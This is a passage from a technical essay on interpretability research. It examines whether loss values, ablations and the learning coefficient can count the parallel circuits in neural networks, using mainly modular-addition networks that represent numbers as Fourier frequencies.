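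The difference between proportional opposition and a growing backup matters for counting circuits. Suppose three parallel circuits each add 15.3 to the margin, and later components cancel 70% of each contribution, leaving a net effect of 4.6 per circuit. Removing one circuit also removes the opposition to it, so the margin falls by 4.6 and the loss rises a hundredfold, as expected if the circuits supply parallel evidence. Proportional opposition therefore makes the direct contributions look too large but doesn't change the result of the double-ablation test. A growing backup does change it, because the remaining circuits' contributions change when one is removed.

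Researchers can reduce these problems by holding some of the network fixed during an ablation. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling had not caused that part of it. But holding every later component fixed would go too far, because the ablation would then measure only a part's direct contribution to the output, and the early steps of a chain would seem to do nothing. The same precautions apply to attention heads, frequencies in a modular addition network, and curvature directions in an image classifier.

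## What the size of the loss can show about the number of circuits

The loss can be calculated from a network's outputs alone, while ablation requires access to its internal parts and a sensible replacement value. If each new circuit made the loss about a hundred times smaller, as Vaintrob estimates, a loss of 0.000001 would be evidence of three circuits. But a network can also lower its loss by becoming more confident or by memorizing a few more examples.

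### One circuit with larger logits

Suppose one circuit gives the right answer on every training input with a margin of 4.6. Tripling every logit raises the margin to 13.8 and lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.000001. Adding two identical circuits in parallel would have the same effect.

Training often has this effect. In a simple network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the logits by *c* to the power of the number of layers, so the network can become more confident by moving its weights further in the direction they already point. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on modular addition without weight decay and compared each update with the direction of the current weights. Once the networks got every training answer right, the updates aligned closely with that direction, with a cosine similarity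 of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean pure scaling).

How far the scaling goes can depend on a minor setting. The common optimizer Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. While the gradient is much larger than ε, the steps stay about the same size even as the gradient shrinks, so the margin *m* keeps growing. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−m), and once it is well below ε, the steps shrink too. Weight decay can then balance them. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that the margin should therefore stop growing near

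m ≈ ln(1/ε).

They tested this with small transformers trained on addition modulo 31. The losses in the table are calculated from their margins.

| ε | Final margin | Loss at that margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 17.9 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 100.0% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 99.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 99.0% |

Changing ε alone made the loss more than a hundred million times smaller without improving test accuracy. Someone who counted one circuit for each hundredfold drop in loss would infer about four extra circuits. Barron and colleagues didn't count circuits, so the number may also have changed, but their formula predicts the margins without using it. They note that such large margins are uncommon in large-scale training. The loss is therefore least reliable as a guide to the number of circuits on toy tasks, where researchers understand the circuits best.

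### When the computer rounds the loss to zero

Very small losses are also hard to measure. To calculate the loss, standard software adds e^(−m) to 1, and if e^(−m) is too small, rounding removes it and the loss comes out as exactly zero. According to Barron and colleagues, this happens when the margin m is above about 5.5 in a common 16-bit format, 16.6 in 32-bit and 36.7 in 64-bit. In the 16-bit format, a network with one circuit of margin 4.6 would have a measurable loss, but the loss of a network with two such circuits would round to zero. In 32-bit, the loss would round to zero once there were four circuits.

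Prieto and colleagues found that rounding also affects training by setting the gradient for the right answer to zero, which can stop a network from generalizing any further. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Grokking or Glitching?* that the gradients for the wrong answers remain, so the gradients no longer sum to zero and the last layer's weights drift. The weights and the layer's inputs then increase each other, and both can grow exponentially. Earlier theory, which ignored rounding, predicted only logarithmic growth in the weights.

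This drift adds a similar amount to every logit and can make even the right answer's logit strongly negative. Raw logits are therefore a poor measure of evidence, and margins between logits are better. Computing only the loss in 64-bit removed the loss spikes that the drift had caused.

### Does regularization lead to more circuits?

Vaintrob argues that regularization makes a network more likely to learn several circuits. After learning a few circuits, and perhaps memorizing the leftover examples, a network gets every training answer right. It can then lower its loss just by scaling up its logits. As the loss shrinks, the gradients that could build another circuit shrink too. A penalty on large weights discourages this scaling, so the network is more likely to lower its loss by learning another circuit.

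*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) studied how loss depends on the weight norm. The researchers rescaled the weights to a fixed norm after every training step and repeated this for different norms. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at larger ones, while test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the norm rose during memorization and then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When they held the norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value, training and test accuracy improved together, and grokking almost disappeared.

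These results show that a large norm lets a network fit its training data without generalizing. They don't show that a smaller norm leads to more circuits, because Liu, Michaud and Tegmark didn't measure circuits or logits. Their experiments on handwritten digits also used squared error, so scaling up the logits couldn't keep lowering the loss.

Prieto and colleagues provide more direct evidence that scaling gets in the way of learning. They removed the part of each update that pointed along the current weights, which largely stopped the network from scaling up its weights but still let it learn. Networks that usually need weight decay to generalize then generalized without the usual delay, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. But these networks went from memorizing to a general rule, so the experiment doesn't show that a network with one general circuit would go on to learn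 a second.

In Varma and colleagues' theory, weight decay can also reduce the number of circuits, sometimes leaving only the most efficient one. It limits scaling but doesn't prevent it. Barron and colleagues' networks still reached a margin of 36.8 with weight decay on. A tiny loss in a regularized network is therefore still weak evidence of several circuits.

### Removing the effect of scale

Scaling up the logits is guaranteed to lower the loss only if the network makes no mistakes. The calibrated two-class predictor that is right on 99% of inputs has an average loss of 0.056. Doubling its logits lowers the loss on the inputs it gets right from 0.010 to 0.0001 but raises the loss on the inputs it gets wrong from 4.6 to 9.2, so the average rises to 0.092.

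Networks that make no mistakes on their training data often make some on held-out data, so held-out loss is a better basis for comparison. But held-out loss also rises when a network becomes overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network to sort photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its held-out loss rose even though its error rate on the same data fell from 29% to 27%.

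Guo and colleagues corrected such overconfidence with temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a trained network's logits by one factor, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. This doesn't change the order of the logits, so the network gives the same answers.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the held-out loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that the best possible adjustment of the output probabilities would remove, and refinement error is the rest. Temperature scaling doesn't change the refinement error, so the paper uses the loss after scaling to estimate it. For the predictor with doubled logits, the best scaling multiplies the logits by one half, which brings the loss back to 0.056. The refinement error is 0.056 and the calibration error is 0.036.

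This control distinguishes the two networks that had the same training loss of 0.000001. Suppose every circuit in both networks is right 99% of the time on held-out data, and the three circuits in the second network make independent errors. After temperature scaling, the one-circuit network has a loss of 0.056 and the three-circuit network has a loss of 0.0017, about 33 times smaller.

A single factor can't correct every kind of overconfidence, though. Suppose a network has two independent circuits but gives one twice the weight of the other. Its loss is 0.047, and the best factor lowers it only to 0.025, compared with 0.015 for the same two circuits with equal weights. It would be hard to tell from the loss alone whether this network had one circuit or two.

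One very good circuit can also produce a low loss after temperature scaling. A single circuit that is right on about 99.98% of inputs would have a loss of 0.0017, the same as the three circuits. Temperature scaling removes differences in confidence, but ablation is needed to tell whether a network is more accurate because it has more circuits or because it has better ones.

### Comparing networks with the same weight norm

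Researchers can also limit scaling by comparing networks with the same weight norm, using the rescaling method from *Omnigrok*. But a lower loss at the same norm doesn't necessarily mean more circuits. Under Varma and colleagues' assumption that a circuit's logits grow as its norm raised to the power κ, two equally efficient circuits that share a fixed norm have a combined logit of

2 × (1/√2)^κ = 2^(1 − κ/2)

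times the logit of one circuit with the whole norm. The ratio is 1.4 when κ is 1, but only 0.5 when κ is 4. In a deep network, the smaller loss could therefore belong to the network with fewer circuits.

### When there are no held-out mistakes

Temperature scaling can't distinguish one circuit from several in a network that makes no mistakes on held-out data, such as one that has fully learned modular addition. Multiplying the logits by a larger factor always lowers the loss, which approaches zero whether the network has one circuit or ten. In Berta and colleagues' terms, the refinement error is zero because the outputs fully determine the label.

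A small test set can make an imperfect network look perfect. If a network adds up the outputs of three independent circuits that are each right 99% of the time, it gives the wrong answer on about 3 inputs in 10,000. About three in four test sets of 1,000 inputs would contain none of these mistakes.

### The effect of memorizing one example

Memorization also limits what the training loss can show. Suppose a network is undecided between two classes on one of its *n* training examples. Memorizing the example lowers the loss on that example from 0.69 to nearly zero, so the average loss falls by about 0.69/n, or roughly 1/n. Vaintrob estimates that each spare parameter can memorize about one example, so a large network could lower its loss this way many times.

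With 10,000 training examples, memorizing one lowers the average loss by about 0.0001. A second parallel circuit with a margin of 4.6 lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001, about as much as memorizing 100 examples. A third lowers it from 0.0001 to 0.000001, about as much as memorizing one. The training loss therefore can't show whether the network learned a third circuit or memorized one more example. With a million training examples, the third circuit would lower the loss about as much as memorizing 100 examples, so smaller differences in loss are meaningful with larger datasets.

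Held-out loss avoids the problem for examples that occur only once. But some memorized cases also occur in the test data. Vaintrob's examples include irregular French verbs and a quotation from niche fiction that fans have posted online a few dozen times. Removing duplicates from the test data helps with exact copies, but less with special cases that recur in slightly different forms.

### How precise an explanation has to be

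In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob argues that an interpretation of a network is valid only at a stated level of precision. For example, counts of short word sequences can account for most of the drop in a large language model's loss during training, but they don't explain how the model works. At the other extreme, a complete explanation would have to include every memorized example and all the noise from training.

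The number of circuits needed to explain a network also depends on how precisely they must match its loss. Suppose three parallel circuits each contribute a margin of 4.6. If differences in loss below 0.001 don't matter, two of the circuits are enough to explain the network. If the threshold is 0.00001, all three are needed.

Vaintrob proposes choosing a loss and repeating the experiment on a weakened version of the network that has that loss. To find that version, the researcher makes a series of weakened networks and measures the loss of each. Checkpoints saved during training are not ideal for this, because a network often learns narrow behaviours before general ones, whereas a weakened version should lose its narrow behaviours first. He suggests adding noise to the weights instead, while using gradient descent to keep the loss near the chosen value.

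Vaintrob suggests setting the increase in loss to the gap between a model's loss and that of a much better model on the same data. He would count a behaviour as general if it survives when the weaker model's loss is raised by that amount. He presents this as an idea for experiments and accepts that loss may not be the best measure of precision. He also warns that insufficiently regularized models can lower their loss simply by scaling up their largest logits, so a weakened version may differ from the original mainly in the scale of its logits.

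To count circuits, a researcher has to both match the loss and repeat the ablation. Suppose someone weakens the three-circuit network until its loss rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The network may have lost one circuit, or it may have kept all three at two-thirds of their original strength. Both versions have a margin of 9.2. Removing a circuit from the two-circuit version leaves a margin of 4.6 and a loss of 0.01, while removing one from the three-circuit version leaves a margin of 6.1 and a loss of about 0.002.

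### A protocol

None of these studies combined all the controls. A comparison of two networks could use the following steps:

1. Train both networks on the same data with the same optimizer settings, including ε and weight decay, and use several random seeds. Repeat the comparison with the weight norm fixed.
2. Compute the margin and loss on each input in 64-bit precision, and report how they vary as well as their averages.
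3. Remove training examples and near-copies from the held-out data. Fit one scaling factor on half of what remains and measure the loss on the other half.
4. Report the number of held-out mistakes. If there are only a few, don't use the scaled loss to compare the networks.
5. Ignore differences in training loss smaller than about 1/n.
6. Multiply one network's logits by three and repeat the third step. If the scaled loss changes, the control isn't working.
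7. If a difference remains, ablate the suspected circuits one at a time and in pairs, and measure the margin on each input. Repeat this on versions of the network weakened to a stated loss.

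## Modular addition: several frequencies behind each answer

Modular addition is a good task for testing these predictions because researchers know which parts of the network to remove. The network gives the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by a prime number, *p*. For example, with *p* = 11, 4 + 9 gives 2. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer does this. The transformer adds up a handful of waves with different frequencies, each of which peaks at the right answer.

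### Adding numbers on a circle

The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding the angles of two numbers gives their sum modulo *p*, because a full turn returns to the same point. At frequency *k*, consecutive numbers are *k* places apart on the circle, so at frequency 1 they are next to each other.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle at a few frequencies. It combines the two numbers with the identity

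cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. Each candidate answer *c* then gets a logit of roughly

logit of c = sum over k of Aₖ × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the amplitude Aₖ is the strength of frequency *k*. For the right answer, every cosine is 1, the highest value it can have. For a wrong answer, the cosines are all below 1 and partly cancel.

Nanda and colleagues used *p* = 113. Their main network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the possible questions, for 40,000 passes through the data. It soon fitted the training questions but took about 10,000 passes to generalize.

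There are 56 possible frequencies, because *k* and 113 − *k* give the same cosine. The network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency, and the neurons for each frequency affected the logits almost entirely through that frequency.

The frequencies are less separate earlier in the network. Two attention heads mostly handle one frequency each, but the other two strengthen all five, so damage to either of those two could weaken every frequency.

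One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from all the others. At frequency 14, a wrong answer 8 places from the right one has a cosine of 0.998, so it scores almost as high as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990. Both frequencies give high scores to an answer 16 places away (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives it −0.65.

### Removing the frequencies

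Nanda and colleagues defined two measures from this analysis:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies from the logits.

Removing everything except the five key frequencies from the trained network's logits lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the logits had been slightly hurting performance. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

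The researchers also trained four networks with other random seeds. Removing all the key frequencies from these networks' logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 from guessing among 113 answers. So the rest of the logits did not contain a second solution, either memorized or general.

These ablations change the logits directly, so no later component can compensate, and the networks have no LayerNorm to rescale what remains. The results are therefore easier to interpret than those for the name-mover heads. But this test would not detect a backup circuit that responds to damage earlier in the network.

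Excluded loss also shows how the network moved from memorizing to the general rule. For about the first 1,400 passes, it fell together with the training loss, so the network was fitting its data without the key frequencies. It then rose until about pass 9,400 as the training answers came to depend on those frequencies, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorizing solution. During the middle stage, memorization and the rule both contributed to the same training answers, as they did in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking runs.

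Both measures are limited because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes grokking as the controlled setting where this kind of measure has been demonstrated most completely. But removing all the key frequencies together can't show how they combine.

### An example with eleven numbers

In a smaller case, with *p* = 11, the answer to 4 + 9 is 2. Suppose a network uses frequencies 1 and 3, each with an amplitude of 5. The table shows how far each wrong answer's logit falls below the right one's. All figures in this example come from the formula, not from a trained network.

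| Wrong answers | Places from 2 | Margin from frequency 1 | Margin from frequency 3 | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 6 and 9 | 4 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| 7 and 8 | 5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 18.1 |

Frequency 1 barely separates the correct answer, 2, from 1 and 3, while frequency 3 barely separates it from 6 and 9. Each frequency separates 2 well from the pair that the other doesn't, so using both separates 2 well from every wrong answer.

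The next table compares the loss with other arrangements. The first three have the same total amplitude.

| Frequencies | Amplitude of each | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.347 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.0036 |
| All five possible frequencies | 2 | 0.00017 |
| Either 1 or 3, after removing the other | 5 | 0.70 |
| None (guessing) | 0 | 2.40 |

The right answer ranks first in every row except the last, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the networks in those rows. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer. If the neurons follow any chosen frequencies with random phases, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The proof doesn't require a minimum number of different frequencies.

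Splitting the amplitude between two frequencies makes the loss about a hundred times smaller. A single frequency would need an amplitude of about 40 to reach the same loss. Two copies of frequency 1 would have a loss of 0.347, the same as one copy with twice the amplitude, because both copies would separate the same answers poorly.

### Better than the product of the parts

Each frequency by itself lowers the loss from 2.40 to 0.70, about 29% of its starting value. If the two improvements multiplied, the loss would be 2.40 × 0.29 × 0.29, or about 0.20. The actual loss is nearly 60 times smaller. Panickssery and Vaintrob, who estimated the complexity of such networks in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, have remarked that networks with several circuits do better than the product of their parts. This example shows one way that can happen.

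The rule for combining odds also predicts too little improvement. Each frequency alone gives the right answer a probability of 0.495, or odds of 0.98 to 1. Guessing gives prior odds of 1 to 10. If the two frequencies were independent pieces of evidence about whether a candidate is right, the combined odds would be 0.98 × 0.98 / 0.1, or about 9.6 to 1. The actual combined odds are about 280 to 1.

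The rule fails because it assumes that the evidence is independent among wrong candidates. Here, a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency tends to score low at the other. In this idealized network, each frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score nearly as high. Combining the frequencies helps because those close wrong answers differ from one frequency to the other.

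The odds do multiply if we compare the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. Against the answer 3, frequency 1 gives odds of 2.2 to 1, frequency 3 gives about 300 to 1, and the two together give about 670 to 1. The total loss adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers, which hides this relationship.

It also makes the double-ablation test misleading. The formula contains neither backup nor steps in a chain, but L₁₂ − L₁ − L₂ + L₀ comes to 1.0 for the loss, which would suggest backup, and −4.1 for the logarithm of the loss, which would suggest steps in a chain. Measuring the margin against each wrong answer separately gives the correct result, because the two frequencies' contributions to it add exactly.

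For the same reason, each circuit does not reduce the loss by a fixed factor. Removing the first of the two frequencies multiplies the loss by nearly 200, while removing the second multiplies it by only 3.4. With five frequencies at an amplitude of 2, removing one multiplies the loss by about 18.

### The same loss with three, four or five frequencies

You can't tell from a real network's loss how many frequencies it uses. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with the same design and settings, and each had three, four or five key frequencies, but their test losses were nearly the same. The paper also gives a coefficient for each frequency, which measures the strength of its wave on the way to the logits. The last column gives the sum of these coefficients for each network.

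| Key frequencies | Test loss | Total of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | about 260 |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 350 |
| 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 345 |
| 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 350 |
| 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 595 |

The first network's loss is slightly larger than the last one's, but it would be 10,000 times smaller if each extra frequency made the loss a hundred times smaller. The network with three frequencies has much stronger ones, which offsets having fewer, as the *p* = 11 example would suggest. Five networks are a small sample, but they clearly show a case where the loss can't be used to count circuits.

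The totals also suggest why weight decay doesn't leave only the most efficient frequency. Different frequencies give different logits to the wrong answers, so Varma and colleagues' result doesn't apply here, and several frequencies together can reach a given loss with a smaller total amplitude than one alone. Finding out whether they also need a smaller weight norm would require a separate measurement.

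Other networks in the same paper show no simple relationship between the number of frequencies and the loss. Two-layer transformers with three to five key frequencies had test losses from about 0.000001 to 0.065. Networks trained with a dropout rate of 20% had the most frequencies, eight or nine, and the highest losses, from 0.20 to 0.45. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks had not trained long enough and that dropout encourages redundancy.

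### How many frequencies a network learns

The number of frequencies depends strongly on the network's design. The simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number, usually learn every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of 512 neurons learned one frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies for *p* = 23. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also found neurons spread almost evenly over the possible frequencies in a generalized version of the task.

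Other designs use far fewer frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that this drop can be caused by adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding, which lets the network learn its own representation of each number. The number of frequencies then grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus *n*, the number that the sum is divided by. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found a small set of frequencies in networks that process the input one number at a time.

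McCracken and colleagues prove that a small number can be enough. Suppose that *m* frequencies, chosen at random, each have an amplitude of 1. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer's logit will be more than δ*m* below the right one's if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For *n* = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer trails the correct one by more than 0.4. Doubling the modulus raises the required number of frequencies by only about 0.6.

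This explains why a few frequencies are enough, but not why a network doesn't use more. More frequencies give larger margins, as the *p* = 11 example shows, and earlier theoretical work found that the solution with the largest margin uses all of them. A single frequency can also be enough, but McCracken and colleagues report that such solutions are rare and appear only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. They say they don't know why adding an embedding or a layer reduces the number of frequencies so sharply.

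The training method also affects how many frequencies a network needs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, with an alternative called DFC on addition modulo 31, where 15 frequencies are possible. The researchers kept only the strongest frequencies in the input and counted how many the network needed to recover 95% of its full test accuracy. The count was 6.7 for backpropagation and 9.3 for DFC. With ideal cosines, one frequency would give perfect accuracy, so the individual frequencies in these networks must fail on some questions.

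A network can learn its frequencies one after another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 20, representing each number with three waves of different frequencies, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in order, from strongest to weakest. It needed all three because the target output contained all three, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would add a second frequency when the first already gave every right answer.

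### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can use the same frequencies but calculate with them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method of adding angles the Clock. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second method, the Pizza, in networks whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally.

The Pizza averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. For a given sum, the midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. But when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The evidence is then weak. The Pizza's logit at frequency *k* is the Clock's logit multiplied by

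|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|.

With *p* = 11, for example, the numbers in 6 + 4 differ by 2, so frequency 1 contributes 84% of its full strength and frequency 3 only 14%. The numbers in 7 + 2 differ by 5, so frequency 1 contributes 14% and frequency 3 contributes 42%. The two frequencies are therefore weak on different questions, whereas a Clock frequency is equally strong on all of them.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the network's input representation. A Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle, 91.4% with three (although a footnote gives 99.7% for its three main circles), and 100% with all six. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

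The accuracy of individual and combined circles is better evidence for parallel circuits than the Clock results alone. One circle gives far more right answers than guessing would, and its errors are concentrated on particular differences between the two numbers. Other circles make errors on other differences, so combining the circles corrects the errors. Zhong and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which several imperfect models make a prediction together.

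The number of circuits depends on where we count them. The Pizza network has six circles in its input but only three frequencies at its output. Each output frequency gets contributions from two circles, a main one and an accompanying one. The accompanying circles are most useful on the questions where the main ones are weakest, but by themselves they answered only 16.7% of questions correctly.

The researchers also varied how much the network could use attention. As attention increased, networks shifted gradually from the Pizza to the Clock. The researchers therefore think some networks may use a Clock at one frequency and a Pizza at another, though the evidence for several Pizzas in one network is more direct.

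Neither method describes all the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Among one-layer transformers that answered every validation question correctly, only 34% represented the numbers on clear circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The researchers found lines and more complicated curves in some of the others but left analyzing these shapes for later work.

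### One algorithm under the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of a single algorithm that differ only in details. They compare this algorithm with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

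Frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar way, but only approximately. In the *p* = 11 example, frequency 1 gives its highest scores to 1, 2 and 3. Frequency 3 gives its highest scores to 2, 6 and 9. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets. They prove that if neurons follow simple waves, each first-layer neuron is active only on such a group.

To test this, they trained fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers and replaced the neurons' values with fitted waves. Many of the altered networks kept perfect accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, they had to include waves in *a* + *b* as well as those in *a* and *b* alone. These results are good evidence that the description covers many designs, but a replacement could weaken several frequencies without changing any answers, so loss would be a stricter test than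 accuracy.

When the modulus isn't prime, some frequencies divide the candidate answers into groups with exactly equal scores. For a modulus of 66, frequency 11 gives the same score to every number with the same remainder after division by 6. Eleven candidates then tie for the highest score, so a network with only this frequency would be right about one time in eleven. Removing the other frequencies would therefore reduce accuracy as well as raise the loss. McCracken and colleagues found that networks of every design they tried favoured frequencies with exact groups at this modulus, as their comparison with the theorem would predict.

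A frequency isn't always the natural unit, though. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrower networks often had a weaker second frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task need not converge to one frequency.

### What counts as one circuit

The same trained network can contain one circuit or several, depending on the level of description. Nanda and colleagues' main network is an example:

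| Level of description | What is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | neurons that closely follow one frequency | 433 |
| Frequencies | groups of neurons that add a wave to the logits | 5 |
| Algorithm | adding angles on circles | 1 |

Nanda and colleagues say that their networks solve the task with "a single circuit", while Vaintrob cites modular addition as a case of several circuits in parallel, but they agree about what the network does. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, and point out that earlier researchers used it for the computation at one frequency.

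Each of the five frequencies is a circuit by the definition used here. Each also helps the network answer unseen questions, so this network fits the parallel-evidence view. But the frequencies share attention heads, and they don't provide the independent evidence that Vaintrob's odds rule assumes.

Choosing which part of the network to remove and what to replace it with determines the ablated network's loss and how much the margin against each wrong answer changes. These numbers, and the result of the double-ablation test on each margin, are the same whether we call the five frequencies five circuits or parts of one.

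Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies one at a time and all together, but they don't report removing them in pairs. That experiment would take little compute. According to *Grokking on modular addition*, a public repetition of the *p* = 113 training run, reproducing it takes about 21 minutes on a single L4 graphics processor.

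## Measuring how many parameters a solution depends on

The learning coefficient measures roughly how many parameters must be set correctly for a network to keep its low loss. Unlike ablating a frequency, measuring it doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network uses. Panickssery and Vaintrob tested this measure on modular addition in 2023 and found that it distinguished memorizing networks from generalizing ones. It didn't rise with the number of circuits, though it might be expected to if each circuit depends on its own parameters.

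### The volume around a solution

Suppose someone picks weights at random from the region around a trained network's weights. Some of these settings will have a loss within a small amount δ of the minimum. As δ shrinks, their share of the region shrinks roughly as

share ∝ δ^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. Halving δ divides the share by 2^λ, which is about 1,000 if λ is 10. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

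If the loss rises with the square of every parameter, λ is half the number of parameters, so λ is 1 for the loss w₁² + w₂². The loss w₁²w₂⁴ also has two parameters, but its λ is only 1/4. If either parameter is zero, the other can change freely without raising the loss, so many more settings have a low loss. Neural networks usually have a λ far below half their number of parameters, because many changes to their weights have little or no effect on the output.

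### Estimating the coefficient

A network has too many weights for anyone to measure this volume directly. Lau and colleagues instead add noise to the weights and measure how much the loss rises:

estimate = n × β × (average loss under noisy sampling − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/ln n. The sampling method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. It starts from the trained weights and repeats three operations:

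1. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples.
2. Pull the weights slightly back towards their trained values.
3. Add a small random number to each weight.

The gradient moves the weights toward lower loss while the noise moves them randomly, so the weights wander around the trained solution and visit high-loss settings less often than low-loss ones. The researchers discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.

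A simple case shows why this measures the coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of a parameter, noise in that parameter adds 1/2 to the estimate on average, however steep the rise. Parameters that don't affect the loss add nothing, so the estimate is half the number of parameters that do.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known from theory, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier. Its true coefficient is unknown, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparison with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries part of each update into the next) all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Training loss could not distinguish most of these runs because it reached zero in them.

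### The modular addition experiment

Panickssery and Vaintrob trained one-layer networks on addition modulo *p* for several primes up to 53, and averaged the estimates from five runs for each prime. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design to memorize a random operation, which gives each pair of numbers an arbitrary answer.

The estimate grew almost linearly with *p* for the networks that generalized, as about 8*p*, and with the square of *p* for those that memorized. For the memorizing networks, it was almost exactly 0.8*p*² up to *p* = 25, apart from a constant. The networks trained on 80% of the *p*² possible questions, so 0.8*p*² is about one parameter per memorized example. At *p* = 25, the two formulas give 200 for generalizing and 500 for memorizing.

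Above *p* = 25, the memorizing networks still had higher estimates, but these fitted the square law less well. Panickssery and Vaintrob think larger networks would have followed the law to larger values of *p*. The close match to one parameter per example may be partly luck, because the random operation gave both orders of a pair the same answer, so the networks had only about 0.5*p*² different answers to store.

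The largest network had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its estimates were only slightly higher, so the estimates did not simply reflect network size.

The number of circuits made little difference to the estimate either. At *p* = 53, runs learned between four and seven circuits, which Panickssery and Vaintrob counted by looking for clear circles in the network's representation of the numbers. The estimates for these runs were within about 10% of each other. If every circuit had added the same amount, the estimate would have been 75% higher with seven circuits than with four.

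### Why the circuits didn't add up

Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this by the shape of the low-loss region. If a few circuits are enough to keep the loss low, noise can scramble the others. The low-loss region then consists of several overlapping pieces, one for each sufficient set of circuits. They argue that the coefficient is the same where the pieces meet as along any one piece. Methods that estimate the number of parameters from the curvature of the loss would instead give either zero or a number proportional to the number of circuits.

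This could also explain why their estimate of 8*p* parameters was twice what the theory predicted. They calculated that the simplest network with one circuit depends on about 4*p*. They suggest that the low-loss networks in this region have at least two working circuits. All their trained networks had learned at least four.

The amount of noise makes this plausible. Rearranging the estimator gives

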